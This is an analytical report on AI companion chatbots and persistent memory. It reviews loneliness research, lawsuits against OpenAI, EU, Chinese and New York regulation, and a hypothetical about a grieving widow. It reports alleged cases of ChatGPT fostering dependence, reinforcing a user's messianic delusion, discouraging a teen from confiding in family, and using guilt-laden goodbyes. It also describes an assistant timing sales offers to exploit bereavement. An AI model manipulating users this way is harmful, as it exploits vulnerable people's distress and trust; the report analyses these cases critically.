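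Participants who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence. Dependence was low overall, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. Participants who had used companion apps before the trial tended to finish it more dependent, so a study of ChatGPT users may understate the risk for people who seek out companions.

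Some of the evidence that companions help comes from the same researchers who studied the goodbyes. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp, Uğuralp and Puntoni, 2026) reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. App reviews also suggested that companions help lonely users, though reviews can show only a correlation. In the farewell study, De Freitas and colleagues attribute the relief to feeling heard. A chatbot can make someone feel heard within one conversation, so this benefit doesn't necessarily depend on memory either.

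The relief may not last. In the British trial, people felt 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale right after talking to a relationship-seeking model than after talking to a colder one. That difference shrank over the month, with no measurable improvement in loneliness or wellbeing. But Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of the public, many of whom may not have been lonely, so a lasting benefit for lonely people might not show up in the averages.

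Even if companion apps help lonely people, that wouldn't justify pressuring them to stay. When GPT-4o played a user leaving the app Flourish 200 times, none of the replies were manipulative.

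## Lawsuits that blame ChatGPT's memory

Several lawsuits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT used what it remembered to keep vulnerable users talking while they became suicidal or lost touch with reality. This is a stronger claim about memory than any based on the experiments. The plaintiffs call memory a design defect. Three of the suits concern Adam Raine, Michael Lines and Austin Gordon. The suits' accounts of ChatGPT's conduct and OpenAI's motives are allegations, and the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which messages to quote.

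### What ChatGPT allegedly remembered

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, and by late autumn he was telling it about loneliness and anxiety. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 and amended their complaint in October. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called the suit the first of its kind against the company. In the amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, by the family's law firm Edelson PC, his parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from opening up to his mother and helped him plan his death.

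They say ChatGPT's memory stored his values, tastes and philosophical beliefs, and that ChatGPT used these to write replies that would appeal to him. The memory had also allegedly recorded his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother knew only the side of him he chose to show, while ChatGPT had "seen it all". But even without memory of past chats, an assistant could write that to anyone who had confided in it earlier in the same chat. Kirk and colleagues' trial also suggested that a warm assistant can seem to remember someone without storing anything.

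Adam's last conversation contains a better sign of recall, because ChatGPT mentioned a date he had given for his death. But the quoted exchange doesn't show where ChatGPT got the date, and he might have given it earlier in the same chat.

In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents' complaint quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This history makes it harder to prove a single cause, but it also means he needed especially careful replies.

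Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, survived a suicide attempt in late March 2025 and sued in June 2026. He had told ChatGPT by autumn 2024 that he had bipolar disorder and was taking medication. He alleges in Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* that ChatGPT saved this information and used it in later conversations to create intimacy and dependence. During a manic episode, he came to believe he was Jesus Christ. When he worried that he was deluded, ChatGPT allegedly told him "doubt is part of the journey", and later wrote to him as if it were Jesus.

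If ChatGPT had stored his diagnosis, it should have treated his belief as a possible symptom. Lines's lawyers make much the same point, so they blame OpenAI both for using his history to keep him engaged and for failing to use it to protect him. Adam's parents also make both arguments. They allege that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to ignore the evidence it had accumulated and to assume innocent intent at each new interaction.

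Both arguments could be right, but they suggest different remedies. A company might store less about a user's distress to keep the assistant from exploiting it, but might have to carry warning signs from one chat to the next to protect the same user.

Austin Gordon's mother filed the third suit, *Gray v. OpenAI*, in January 2026, after he died in autumn 2025. According to Courthouse News, she alleges that he became emotionally dependent on ChatGPT in late 2024 while struggling with the end of a long relationship. He called it Juniper, and it called him Seeker. CBS News reports that she also alleges ChatGPT had information about his mental health struggles and turned his favourite childhood book into a "suicide lullaby" shortly before he died.

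Memory could have carried the nicknames and the book from one chat to another. But Gordon could have brought the nicknames back with a greeting, or mentioned the book in the same conversation. In its response to the suit, OpenAI said that it had continued to improve ChatGPT's replies in sensitive moments with help from clinicians, but it didn't address what memory contributed.

The Raine and Lines complaints come from different law firms, but both allege in the same words that ChatGPT built a "comprehensive psychiatric profile" and used it to keep the user engaged. The shared phrase is not evidence from either person's records, and the passages that contain it quote no entries from such a profile. Lawyers often borrow useful wording, and they may properly do so.

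The Raine complaint also mixes memory with OpenAI's other records. Its list of what memory recorded includes almost four hours of use a day, which looks more like a usage statistic than a saved memory. It also counts 377 messages that OpenAI's moderation software flagged for self-harm. Those flags may help show that OpenAI should have intervened, but they do not show that remembered facts gave ChatGPT more influence over Adam.

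### What ChatGPT could remember at the time

The three cases fall on different sides of 10 April 2025, when OpenAI announced the upgrade that let ChatGPT draw on all past chats as well as saved memories:

| User | Period of the alleged harm | What ChatGPT could carry between chats |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | Late 2024 to 11 April 2025 | Saved memories, with access to past chats announced the day before he died |
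| Michael Lines | February to April 2025, with a suicide attempt in late March | Saved memories until 10 April, then past chats as well |
| Austin Gordon | Late 2024 to autumn 2025 | Saved memories, then past chats from April or June, depending on his plan |

The upgrade cannot explain how Adam's crisis developed, because the crisis began months earlier. He first told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in December 2024, and his parents describe several suicide attempts from March onwards. As a paying subscriber, he might have had the new feature during his last conversation.

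The April change to ChatGPT's memory cannot explain Lines's suicide attempt either. Airline staff removed him from a plane during a manic episode in February, and by 1 March he was telling ChatGPT that he believed he was the "son of man". A "comprehensive psychiatric profile" sounds more like the summaries of past chats that ChatGPT began building in April than the short notes it kept before.

Only Gordon's last months clearly came after the upgrade. ChatGPT could have drawn on years of his conversations by then, but his mother says he became dependent on it in late 2024, before the upgrade. The timing alone doesn't show that memory affected what ChatGPT wrote in October 2025.

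The dates do not rule out that saved memories played a part. If ChatGPT had saved a note that Lines believed he was Christ, and inserted it into each new chat without the doubts he had expressed, it could have repeatedly confirmed the delusion. Bensal and colleagues' tests of memory services point to the same risk. Lawyers may be able to check for such a note in the data files that OpenAI gives users on request.

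One exchange in Lines's complaint suggests that the model's training mattered more than its memory. On 30 October 2025, he asked ChatGPT to let him speak with "the I AM", a name for God. It offered to stay with him "spiritually and emotionally" but said it couldn't impersonate a divine being. OpenAI had recently updated its model to respond better to people in distress. ChatGPT refused even though it could by then draw on the chats in which it had allegedly played Jesus, unless Lines had deleted them or turned memory off.

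Lines's lawyers cite the exchange as proof that OpenAI could have prevented the earlier replies. They may be right, in which case the remedy would have been better training, whether or not ChatGPT had memory. But this is only one exchange, and Lines had recovered from the episode by then, so his messages may have been easier to answer safely.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, the day Adam's parents sued, OpenAI published a post called *Helping people when they need it most*. Edelson PC quotes OpenAI as saying that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an unsafe answer after many more messages.

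This can happen without any memory between chats. After hundreds of messages, a single conversation may contain many replies in which ChatGPT acted as an intimate friend or a religious figure. A model trained to continue text coherently may keep playing that part even when it should stop. This is only a plausible explanation, because the quoted passage doesn't give a cause.

Adam's parents also cite test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5 that August. On their reading, GPT-4o scored 100% at handling requests for self-harm instructions on single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in dialogues with several turns. Those dialogues may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop.

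The explanation fits the heavy use described in the Raine complaint. Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, and his sessions often ran past two in the morning. But the complaint also says he had more than 300 "chats" a day by April. If these were separate conversations, each was probably short and memory would matter more, but "chats" may mean messages, which could have been part of a few very long conversations.

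OpenAI also said it was researching how to make its models behave reliably "across multiple conversations". This suggests that a warning sign in one chat did not always make ChatGPT more careful in the next, so failing to carry information between chats could also be dangerous for someone in a crisis.

Lawyers could look at where the harmful replies occurred to tell whether memory between chats or the length of a single chat explains them. If the replies came late in long chats and used only what the user had written there, ChatGPT didn't need memory between chats to produce them. If it opened a new chat by confirming a delusion that the user had not yet mentioned there, it must have drawn on stored information. A better test would be to run the same version of GPT-4o on the same messages with and without the stored information, repeating each condition many times because the replies vary.

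The suits contain reasonable evidence for two of the four conditions for manipulation. ChatGPT had knowledge, because all three users told it about their distress, and it had an opportunity, because they turned to it during a crisis. The plaintiffs allege that its aim was engagement, which they infer partly from its habit of ending replies with a question or an offer to keep talking. But a model could learn that habit from training on user approval, without anyone at OpenAI intending to prolong a crisis. The suits' passages on memory describe no feedback, such as a record of which replies had kept a particular user talking.

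### Why accounts of the April upgrade can't show cause

Lines also alleges that ChatGPT revived his delusions by recalling earlier conversations while he was recovering. On 8 April 2025, he asked ChatGPT to help him understand what had happened. It allegedly recalled earlier chats about his spiritual "unveiling" and his late mother, and told him he had survived because it "did not let go". On 23 April, it allegedly used stored information to tell him his pain was proof of his divinity.

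The first of these replies came two days before OpenAI announced the upgrade. ChatGPT could still have used a saved memory, or Lines could have continued an old chat that already contained those details. The second came after the upgrade, but ChatGPT had been calling him divine for weeks. To attribute that second reply to the new feature, someone would have to see the context the model received when writing it.

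Users who date a delusion to the memory upgrade also face the problem that OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o about two weeks later. Someone whose beliefs became more extreme at the end of April could have been reacting to either change, both or neither. The illness can also come first, since a person entering a manic episode may sleep less and write to ChatGPT for hours, which gives it more to remember.

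Some users would also have become ill soon after the 10 April upgrade even if it had done no harm. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, although Lines's complaint gives the number as approximately 800,000. People who became ill soon after the upgrade could therefore report the dates honestly and accurately but be wrong about the cause.

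OpenAI could use its own data to test whether the memory upgrade caused delusions. If it did, signs of them should have risen first among subscribers, who got the upgrade in April, and later among free users, who got it in June. In both groups, the rise should have been mostly in accounts with memory turned on. The comparison would be imperfect, because subscribers use ChatGPT differently from free users and the flattering update came between the two releases, but it would be far more informative than individual stories.

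### The suits in court

On 3 February 2026, a judge in San Francisco approved a request to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI, including *Raine* and *Gray*, so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam's father opposed it. The judge paused all 12 cases until a coordination judge took over. Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which courts also call JCCP 5431, contains the order and the lawyers' request.

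The order determines how the courts will handle the cases and does not address whether memory is a defect. The lawyers' request includes the phrase "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details", which comes from the Raine complaint. In a similar suit against Character.AI, a judge had already let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. That ruling let the family try to prove its case but did not decide whether the chatbot caused the harm.

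California law also limits OpenAI's defense. A provision that Tech Justice Law cites bars a company that developed an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs still have to connect the harm to OpenAI's design, and if they blame memory in particular, they have to show what it contributed.

State governments have since sued as well. The Florida Attorney General's Office filed the first state suit, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), on 1 June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. These eight states filed separately, but they share the same lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

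The eight states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which relays Reuters. They want financial penalties and changes to how ChatGPT works. Some also want OpenAI to delete personal information it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving safeguards such as parental controls and break reminders.

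Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 23 October. Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification* reports that the state wants to bar minors from ChatGPT and have an independent evaluator approve new models before Texans can use them. IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* reports that the petition also cites Adam Raine's death. OpenAI said it was committed to working with states on rules for the whole industry. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that by 17 November, California's attorney general had also sued, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims.

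These news reports mention agreeable design, delusions and children's data, but not memory. Short summaries leave out most of a long complaint, so the omission is weak evidence of how much the states rely on memory. A state might win a consumer protection case by proving that OpenAI misled people about safety, without the court having to decide what memory did to any particular user.

The private suits are more likely to bring memory records into evidence, because those plaintiffs have to explain how ChatGPT's design harmed a specific person. The most useful records would be the dated saved memories and the full context behind each disputed reply. When the judge paused the 12 cases in February, he told both sides to keep negotiating over outstanding requests for evidence.

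## The European ban on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability

The European Union has banned some manipulative AI systems, and the ban can apply before anyone comes to harm, whereas the families suing OpenAI in the United States have to show what ChatGPT did to a particular person. The ban is in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and took effect on 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that manipulate or deceive people in ways likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems likely to cause such harm by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

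Two days later, the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets both points. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

### A subscription offered on the anniversary

Suppose Elena tells a free assistant that her husband died on 14 March. Over the next few months she talks to it about him, mostly late at night. On 14 March the following year, the app sends her a notification. When she opens it, the assistant mentions her husband by name, says the evenings must be hard, and offers a €15-a-month plan that would let her talk to it all night. It doesn't tell her that the company's software delayed the offer until that date because grieving people are more likely to accept.

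Point (a) applies only if all of these are true:

1. A company has put the AI system on the market or into use.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
4. That behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. Elena's app clearly meets the first condition, which applies to both the company that supplies a system and any business that uses it.

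### The technique

Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, for example through images shown too briefly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The AI Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative" techniques, but the Commission takes them to be techniques meant to influence people's behaviour in ways that undermine their autonomy. It gives the example of a system that uses someone's personal data to write highly persuasive messages.

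In another example, closer to Elena's case, an advertising system secretly infers people's emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation. Elena's app does much the same with a stored date instead of an emotion sensor. If the company had sent every user the same offer on 14 March, the message might have upset Elena just as much, but it wouldn't have exploited her grief.

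The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from reinforcement learning on human feedback. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval could therefore count, although nobody instructed it to target susceptible people. A regulator applying Article 5 doesn't have to resolve the philosophical dispute over whether software without intentions can manipulate. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. A company that trained its assistant to sell subscriptions and never checked which users it was pressuring would struggle to rely on this exception.

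### Distorted behaviour

The technique must appreciably impair Elena's ability to make an informed decision and lead her to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. In the Commission's view, making an informed decision includes understanding how the system might affect one's behaviour, so hiding the reason for the date counts against the company.

A plan to time offers to anniversaries would be evidence of an objective, and a regulator that found no such plan could rely on the effect instead. The Commission says the effect need only be likely. But point (a) also refers to "causing" people to take a decision, and a court might read that word more strictly than the Commission does. The Commission itself says authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because they carry the AI Act's highest fines.

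EU consumer law usually considers how a practice would affect an average consumer. The Commission takes the same approach to Article 5 but lets authorities consider a specific person when the manipulation is highly personalised. This matters for assistants with memory, which can use details that are significant only to a particular user, such as the date 14 March.

### Significant harm

The harm to Elena is probably too small for the ban to apply. The Commission considers physical, psychological and financial harm, and weighs how severe it is, how long it lasts and how easily it can be reversed. A charge of €15 a month that she can cancel is small and reversible. If 100,000 bereaved people accepted the offer, the company would collect €1.5 million a month. The number of people affected is relevant, but the Commission says the effect on individuals must be significant in each case.

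The answer could change if the assistant sold her something whenever she felt low, until she had spent her savings, or if it discouraged her from seeing friends and she became dependent on it. The Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up over time and may not be apparent at first.

Memory would make it harder for the company to claim it couldn't have foreseen the harm. The Commission accepts that a provider may be unable to predict depression caused by events in someone's life that it doesn't know about. But Elena's provider has a record of her husband's death and of what she says at night.

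### Which vulnerabilities point (b) covers

Point (b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability that comes from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if they use no manipulative technique. A regulator still has to show material distortion and significant harm, but doesn't have to show that the system appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that people in these groups are already less able to make such decisions.

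Elena is 45, healthy and comfortably off, so point (b) probably doesn't protect her, and she would have to rely on point (a). The Commission accepts that a vulnerability can be emotional, but only if it results from belonging to one of the three groups. It excludes "grievances or loneliness" because anyone may experience them. It doesn't mention grief, but the same reasoning would exclude it, along with ordinary fear and low mood. Many of the entries that would be most useful to a manipulator, such as the loneliness and fear of failure that Dash and colleagues found in ChatGPT's memories, therefore don't bring a user under point (b) on their own.

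Point (b) does not protect Joan, the payroll worker, while she fears redundancy, even though an assistant might be able to frighten her more easily then than after she lost her job. If she did lose it, point (b) might protect her, because the Commission says that temporary unemployment can count as a specific socio-economic situation.

Changing the facts of Elena's case changes the answer:

| Change | Does point (b) apply to her vulnerability? | Likely result under Article 5 |
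|---|---|---|
| None | Probably not | Point (a) could apply, but the harm is probably too small |
| She is 13 and has lost her father | Yes, because of her age | One cheap subscription is probably not enough, but fostering a harmful attachment could be |
| She is deeply in debt, and the app sells her a €4,000 memorial on credit | Yes, if it exploits her debt | Probably prohibited if the loan would do serious financial damage |
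| She has had severe depression for years | Possibly, as a disability | Prohibited if exploiting it is likely to cause significant harm |
| The product is free | Probably not | Point (a) could apply if using the product causes serious psychological or physical harm |

The Commission sets a lower threshold for harm to children, because a risk that is acceptable for adults may not be acceptable for them. It also regards children as particularly prone to forming attachments to AI. One of its examples is a system that simulates emotions, fosters an unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long a child spends with it.

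In the debt case, a regulator would have to connect the sale to Elena's debt. If the assistant offered credit because it remembered that she accepts any deal that delays payment, it would be exploiting her financial situation. If it used only her grief, her debt would make the harm worse but might not bring the case under point (b). A company couldn't avoid the ban by leaving the word "debt" out of her profile, since the Commission's examples include targeting people through their postcodes.

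A free product can break the law because neither point requires a sale. Suppose the assistant imitated Elena's husband, begged her to stay each night and told her that her sister didn't understand her. If she stopped sleeping and withdrew from her family, a regulator could argue that this was significant harm even though she had paid nothing.

### Companion apps and lawful persuasion

The guidelines give two contrasting examples of companion apps. The first uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour or harm to others. The Commission supports this example with Zhang and colleagues' study of Replika. The second is also designed to seem human and emotionally responsive, which makes users more engaged. The Commission considers this app lawful under Article 5 as long as it uses no other manipulative practices likely to cause serious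 harm or unhealthy dependency.

An app can therefore be warm, remember birthdays and hold people's attention without breaking the ban. The goodbye tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested would probably also fall outside the ban if they only kept an adult talking for another minute. A regulator would have a stronger case if an app used them every night on a teenager who was losing sleep.

Persuasion remains lawful. According to the Commission, it can appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it must be open about its aims, give accurate information and leave people free to decide. Recital 29 in the AI Act's preamble adds that common, lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Elena's company could advertise the paid plan to her because she often uses the free one. It could also ask her in January whether she wanted to hear from it on the anniversary, and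 tell her that it might suggest the plan. The Commission treats a person's knowledge of a technique and free consent to it as signs of persuasion rather than manipulation.

Article 5 also allows some hidden influence. The Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and considers this lawful because the long-term benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort.

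### How a regulator could prove effect and harm

The best evidence of an effect would often come from the company's own experiments. Suppose it had sent the offer to a random half of its bereaved users on the anniversary and to the other half on an ordinary day. If 12% accepted on the anniversary and 4% on the ordinary day, about two thirds of the anniversary sales would be due to the date. Companies commonly run such comparisons to increase sales.

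The difference would show that the date influenced people, but not that it impaired their judgement, since some might really have wanted company that evening. A better test would add a third group, who received the offer on the anniversary and were told why it came then. If acceptances in that group fell back to about 4%, that would suggest the secrecy had produced the extra sales. A high rate of cancellations a week later would also suggest that people regretted the decision.

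Harm would be harder to prove. A regulator could examine spending, hours of use, complaints and medical evidence, and the Commission also accepts existing scientific knowledge. The company could cite the results on memory from Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, and the regulator could cite the results on dependency. But the trial did not test sales pitches timed to a bereavement.

Elena couldn't gather most of this evidence herself. She might find her husband's death recorded in her memory profile, but the rule that set the date would be in the company's systems. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the AI Act, can demand documents and data from companies. Anyone can complain to these authorities, so Elena wouldn't need to prove her case before they investigated.

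### Data protection law and the Replika fine

The GDPR can apply even when there is no significant harm. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, must tell people what it does with the data, and generally can't reuse it for an incompatible purpose. Using software to predict that Elena is likely to buy on 14 March would be profiling, which means evaluating a person through automated processing of their data. She has the right to object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company would then have to stop, but she is unlikely to object if she doesn't know about the profiling.

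Companies generally need explicit consent or another specific exception to use the GDPR's special categories of data, which include health data. A note that Elena takes antidepressants would be health data, but a husband's death alone doesn't fall into any of the categories. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can also be covered if it reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, so months of late-night messages about not coping might qualify.

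Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has already used the GDPR against a companion app. In February 2023, it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data because it was concerned about children and emotionally fragile people using an app that acts on their mood. In April 2025, it fined Luka €5 million for not identifying a proper legal basis for its processing, giving users an inadequate privacy notice, and having no age checks when the authority first intervened, even though Luka claimed to exclude minors.

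The Garante fined Luka without relying on the AI Act or finding that Replika had manipulated anyone. It did not have to prove that any conversation had changed what a user did. The same approach could work against Elena's company if it had told users that it stored their conversations to give better answers, but then used those conversations to time its sales.

### Consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

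The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices fits Elena's case better than Article 5 does. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change a consumer's decision, and the Commission confirms that it does not require significant harm. When authorities judge whether a practice is aggressive, they consider its timing and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The death of a husband would surely qualify, and the company's own records would help show that it knew.

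Even so, a regulator would have to show that the company used its position to pressure Elena and significantly limited her freedom of choice. One gentle offer might not be enough. A warning that the assistant would forget her husband unless she paid that night would make a much stronger case.

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the directive and keep its main rules. In a policy brief that May, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, had called for an ambitious law, arguing that manipulative and addictive design follows predictably from businesses that depend on engagement. Several parts of the proposal would matter for assistants with memory:

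- *Personal circumstances.* Authorities would judge a practice that mainly affects vulnerable consumers from the viewpoint of an average member of that group, if the trader could reasonably foresee the vulnerability. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that this includes vulnerability due to personal circumstances, which could cover bereavement.
- *Sensitive data.* EU law already bars online platforms from using sensitive data to target advertising. The proposal would extend this to all websites and apps, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).
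- *Simulated relationships.* Adults could switch off certain features that encourage excessive use. A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists unprompted notifications and simulated relationships among them.
- *Paid recommendations.* An AI agent that can make purchases would have to disclose any payment its provider receives for proposing a contract, and get the consumer's confirmation, as William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains. If Joan's assistant could enrol her in the data analysis course, it would have to reveal the commission. If it could only recommend the course, this particular rule might not apply.

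The proposal would also blacklist "confirm shaming", which William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026) illustrates with the message "We're sad to see you go". This message resembles an AI companion asking a user to stay, but it is unclear whether the rule would cover what a chatbot writes in conversation.

Critics object that the proposal leaves it to adults to switch off addictive features. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, called this a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. The objection is especially strong for companion apps, because someone who depends on a simulated relationship may be the least likely to turn it off.

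The proposal could make manipulation easier to prove. Judges and authorities could require companies to disclose how an online practice was designed, how it works and how it affects consumers' behaviour, according to Jones Day's *The European Commission Proposes An Offline And Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In Elena's case, that could include the rule used to choose 14 March and the results of any sales experiments. In early December 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet agreed on the text. The rules would apply 12 months after the final law entered into force.

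### Penalties and cases so far

A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €70 million. These penalties have applied since August 2025, six months after the ban took effect.

By early December 2026, no authority was publicly known to have fined a company under point (a) or (b), and no decision had applied either point to an assistant's memory. Authorities may have unannounced investigations. They have also had other priorities. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images by the Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators, though the British regulators can't enforce the AI Act. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to add two prohibitions to Article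 5 from 2 December, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports. They concern AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and do not extend the rules on manipulation to grief or loneliness.

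## Companion chatbot rules in China and the United States

China bans companion chatbots from psychologically manipulating users and, unlike Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, does not require the harm to be significant. American states have mostly required their makers to warn users and respond to crises. In both countries, the effect of these rules depends heavily on what counts as a companion, because a general assistant with memory can store as much information about its user as a companion chatbot does.

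### What China's rules prohibit

Five government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and that offer the public continuing emotional interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, includes these provisions:

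- *Manipulation.* Providers may not use psychological manipulation or similar means to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests.
- *Dependence.* They may not indulge users so much that they cause emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. They also may not make dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service.
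- *Time.* They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows signs of dependence, they must also point out prominently that an AI is writing the replies.
- *Leaving.* When a user asks to leave by using a button, a voice command or a keyword, the service must stop promptly. It may not prolong the conversation to hold the user back.
- *Conversation data.* Users can copy and delete their chat records. Providers need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations, and clear consent to give conversation data to third parties, unless another law provides otherwise.

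The full text of China's rules applies the two-hour reminder to all users, although an English summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) limits it to users who show signs of dependence.

The rule on leaving closely matches the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. A companion that answered a request to log off with "before you go, I want to say one more thing" would probably break the rule. It is less clear whether "I'm going to bed" counts as a request to end the service.

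The rule on training data leaves a larger gap, because an assistant can use a memory without being trained on it. The rule would make it harder to train a model on users' most sensitive disclosures, but it would not stop the model from reading about Joan's fear of redundancy and using it in a sales pitch. The ban on manipulation might prevent that, and China's general data protection law also applies.

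Providers must also recognise when users are in extreme distress, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if someone's life is in danger. To do this, companies have to monitor users' moods, so the rules require them to collect some of the information a manipulator would want. The other provisions are meant to prevent its misuse.

The fines are small. If no other law sets a penalty, a company that refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. Regulators can also order the company to stop the service, which would matter far more to a large company than the fine.

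### How Chinese companies responded

The companies behind several of China's largest assistants moved to drop custom personas. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reports that Tencent removed them from Yuanbao in June. Alibaba scheduled the removal of Qwen's human-like agents for 10 July, and ByteDance set 15 July for removing personas from Doubao, which has more than 300 million monthly users. Popular personas had included virtual partners, unlicensed therapists and copies of pop idols, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*.

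Ma and Zhang (2026) report in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that ByteDance attributed the change to "product adjustment". Users could export their conversations until 15 October, when the company planned to delete them permanently. Some users objected that they were losing long-term companions. One industry observer suggested that the personas may also have made too little money, so the rules may not have been the only reason for the change.

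ByteDance also directed Doubao's users to a separate companion app, so part of the business moved to another product. None of these reports mentions any change to what the main assistants remember. The companies may believe that an assistant without a persona falls outside the rules.

It would be only partly safe to rely on that belief. The rules exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, but only where the service involves no continuing emotional interaction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that the effect of the government's December 2025 draft would depend on whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text is narrower than the draft but doesn't fully settle the question. An assistant that Joan asked only about payroll would be a work assistant, but if it also comforted her every Sunday night, a regulator could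 argue that the rules applied.

### When an assistant counts as a companion in the United States

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The statute, in New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by doing all of the following:

1. retaining information from earlier sessions, along with the user's preferences, to personalise the interaction and encourage further engagement
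2. asking unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct reply
3. keeping up a continuing dialogue about personal matters.

New York's definition therefore requires memory, but memory alone does not satisfy it. ChatGPT retains information to personalise its replies, and many people discuss personal matters with it. But for the law to cover it, a court would also have to find that it asks unprompted emotional questions and that OpenAI designed it to simulate a relationship. The law also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, which gives the maker of a general assistant another defence.

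Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reads the law as also covering chatbots that merely act as companions, which is hard to reconcile with the words "designed to simulate". A company could also avoid the definition by training its assistant never to ask about feelings unprompted, and still use what the assistant remembers about a user's feelings to time a sale.

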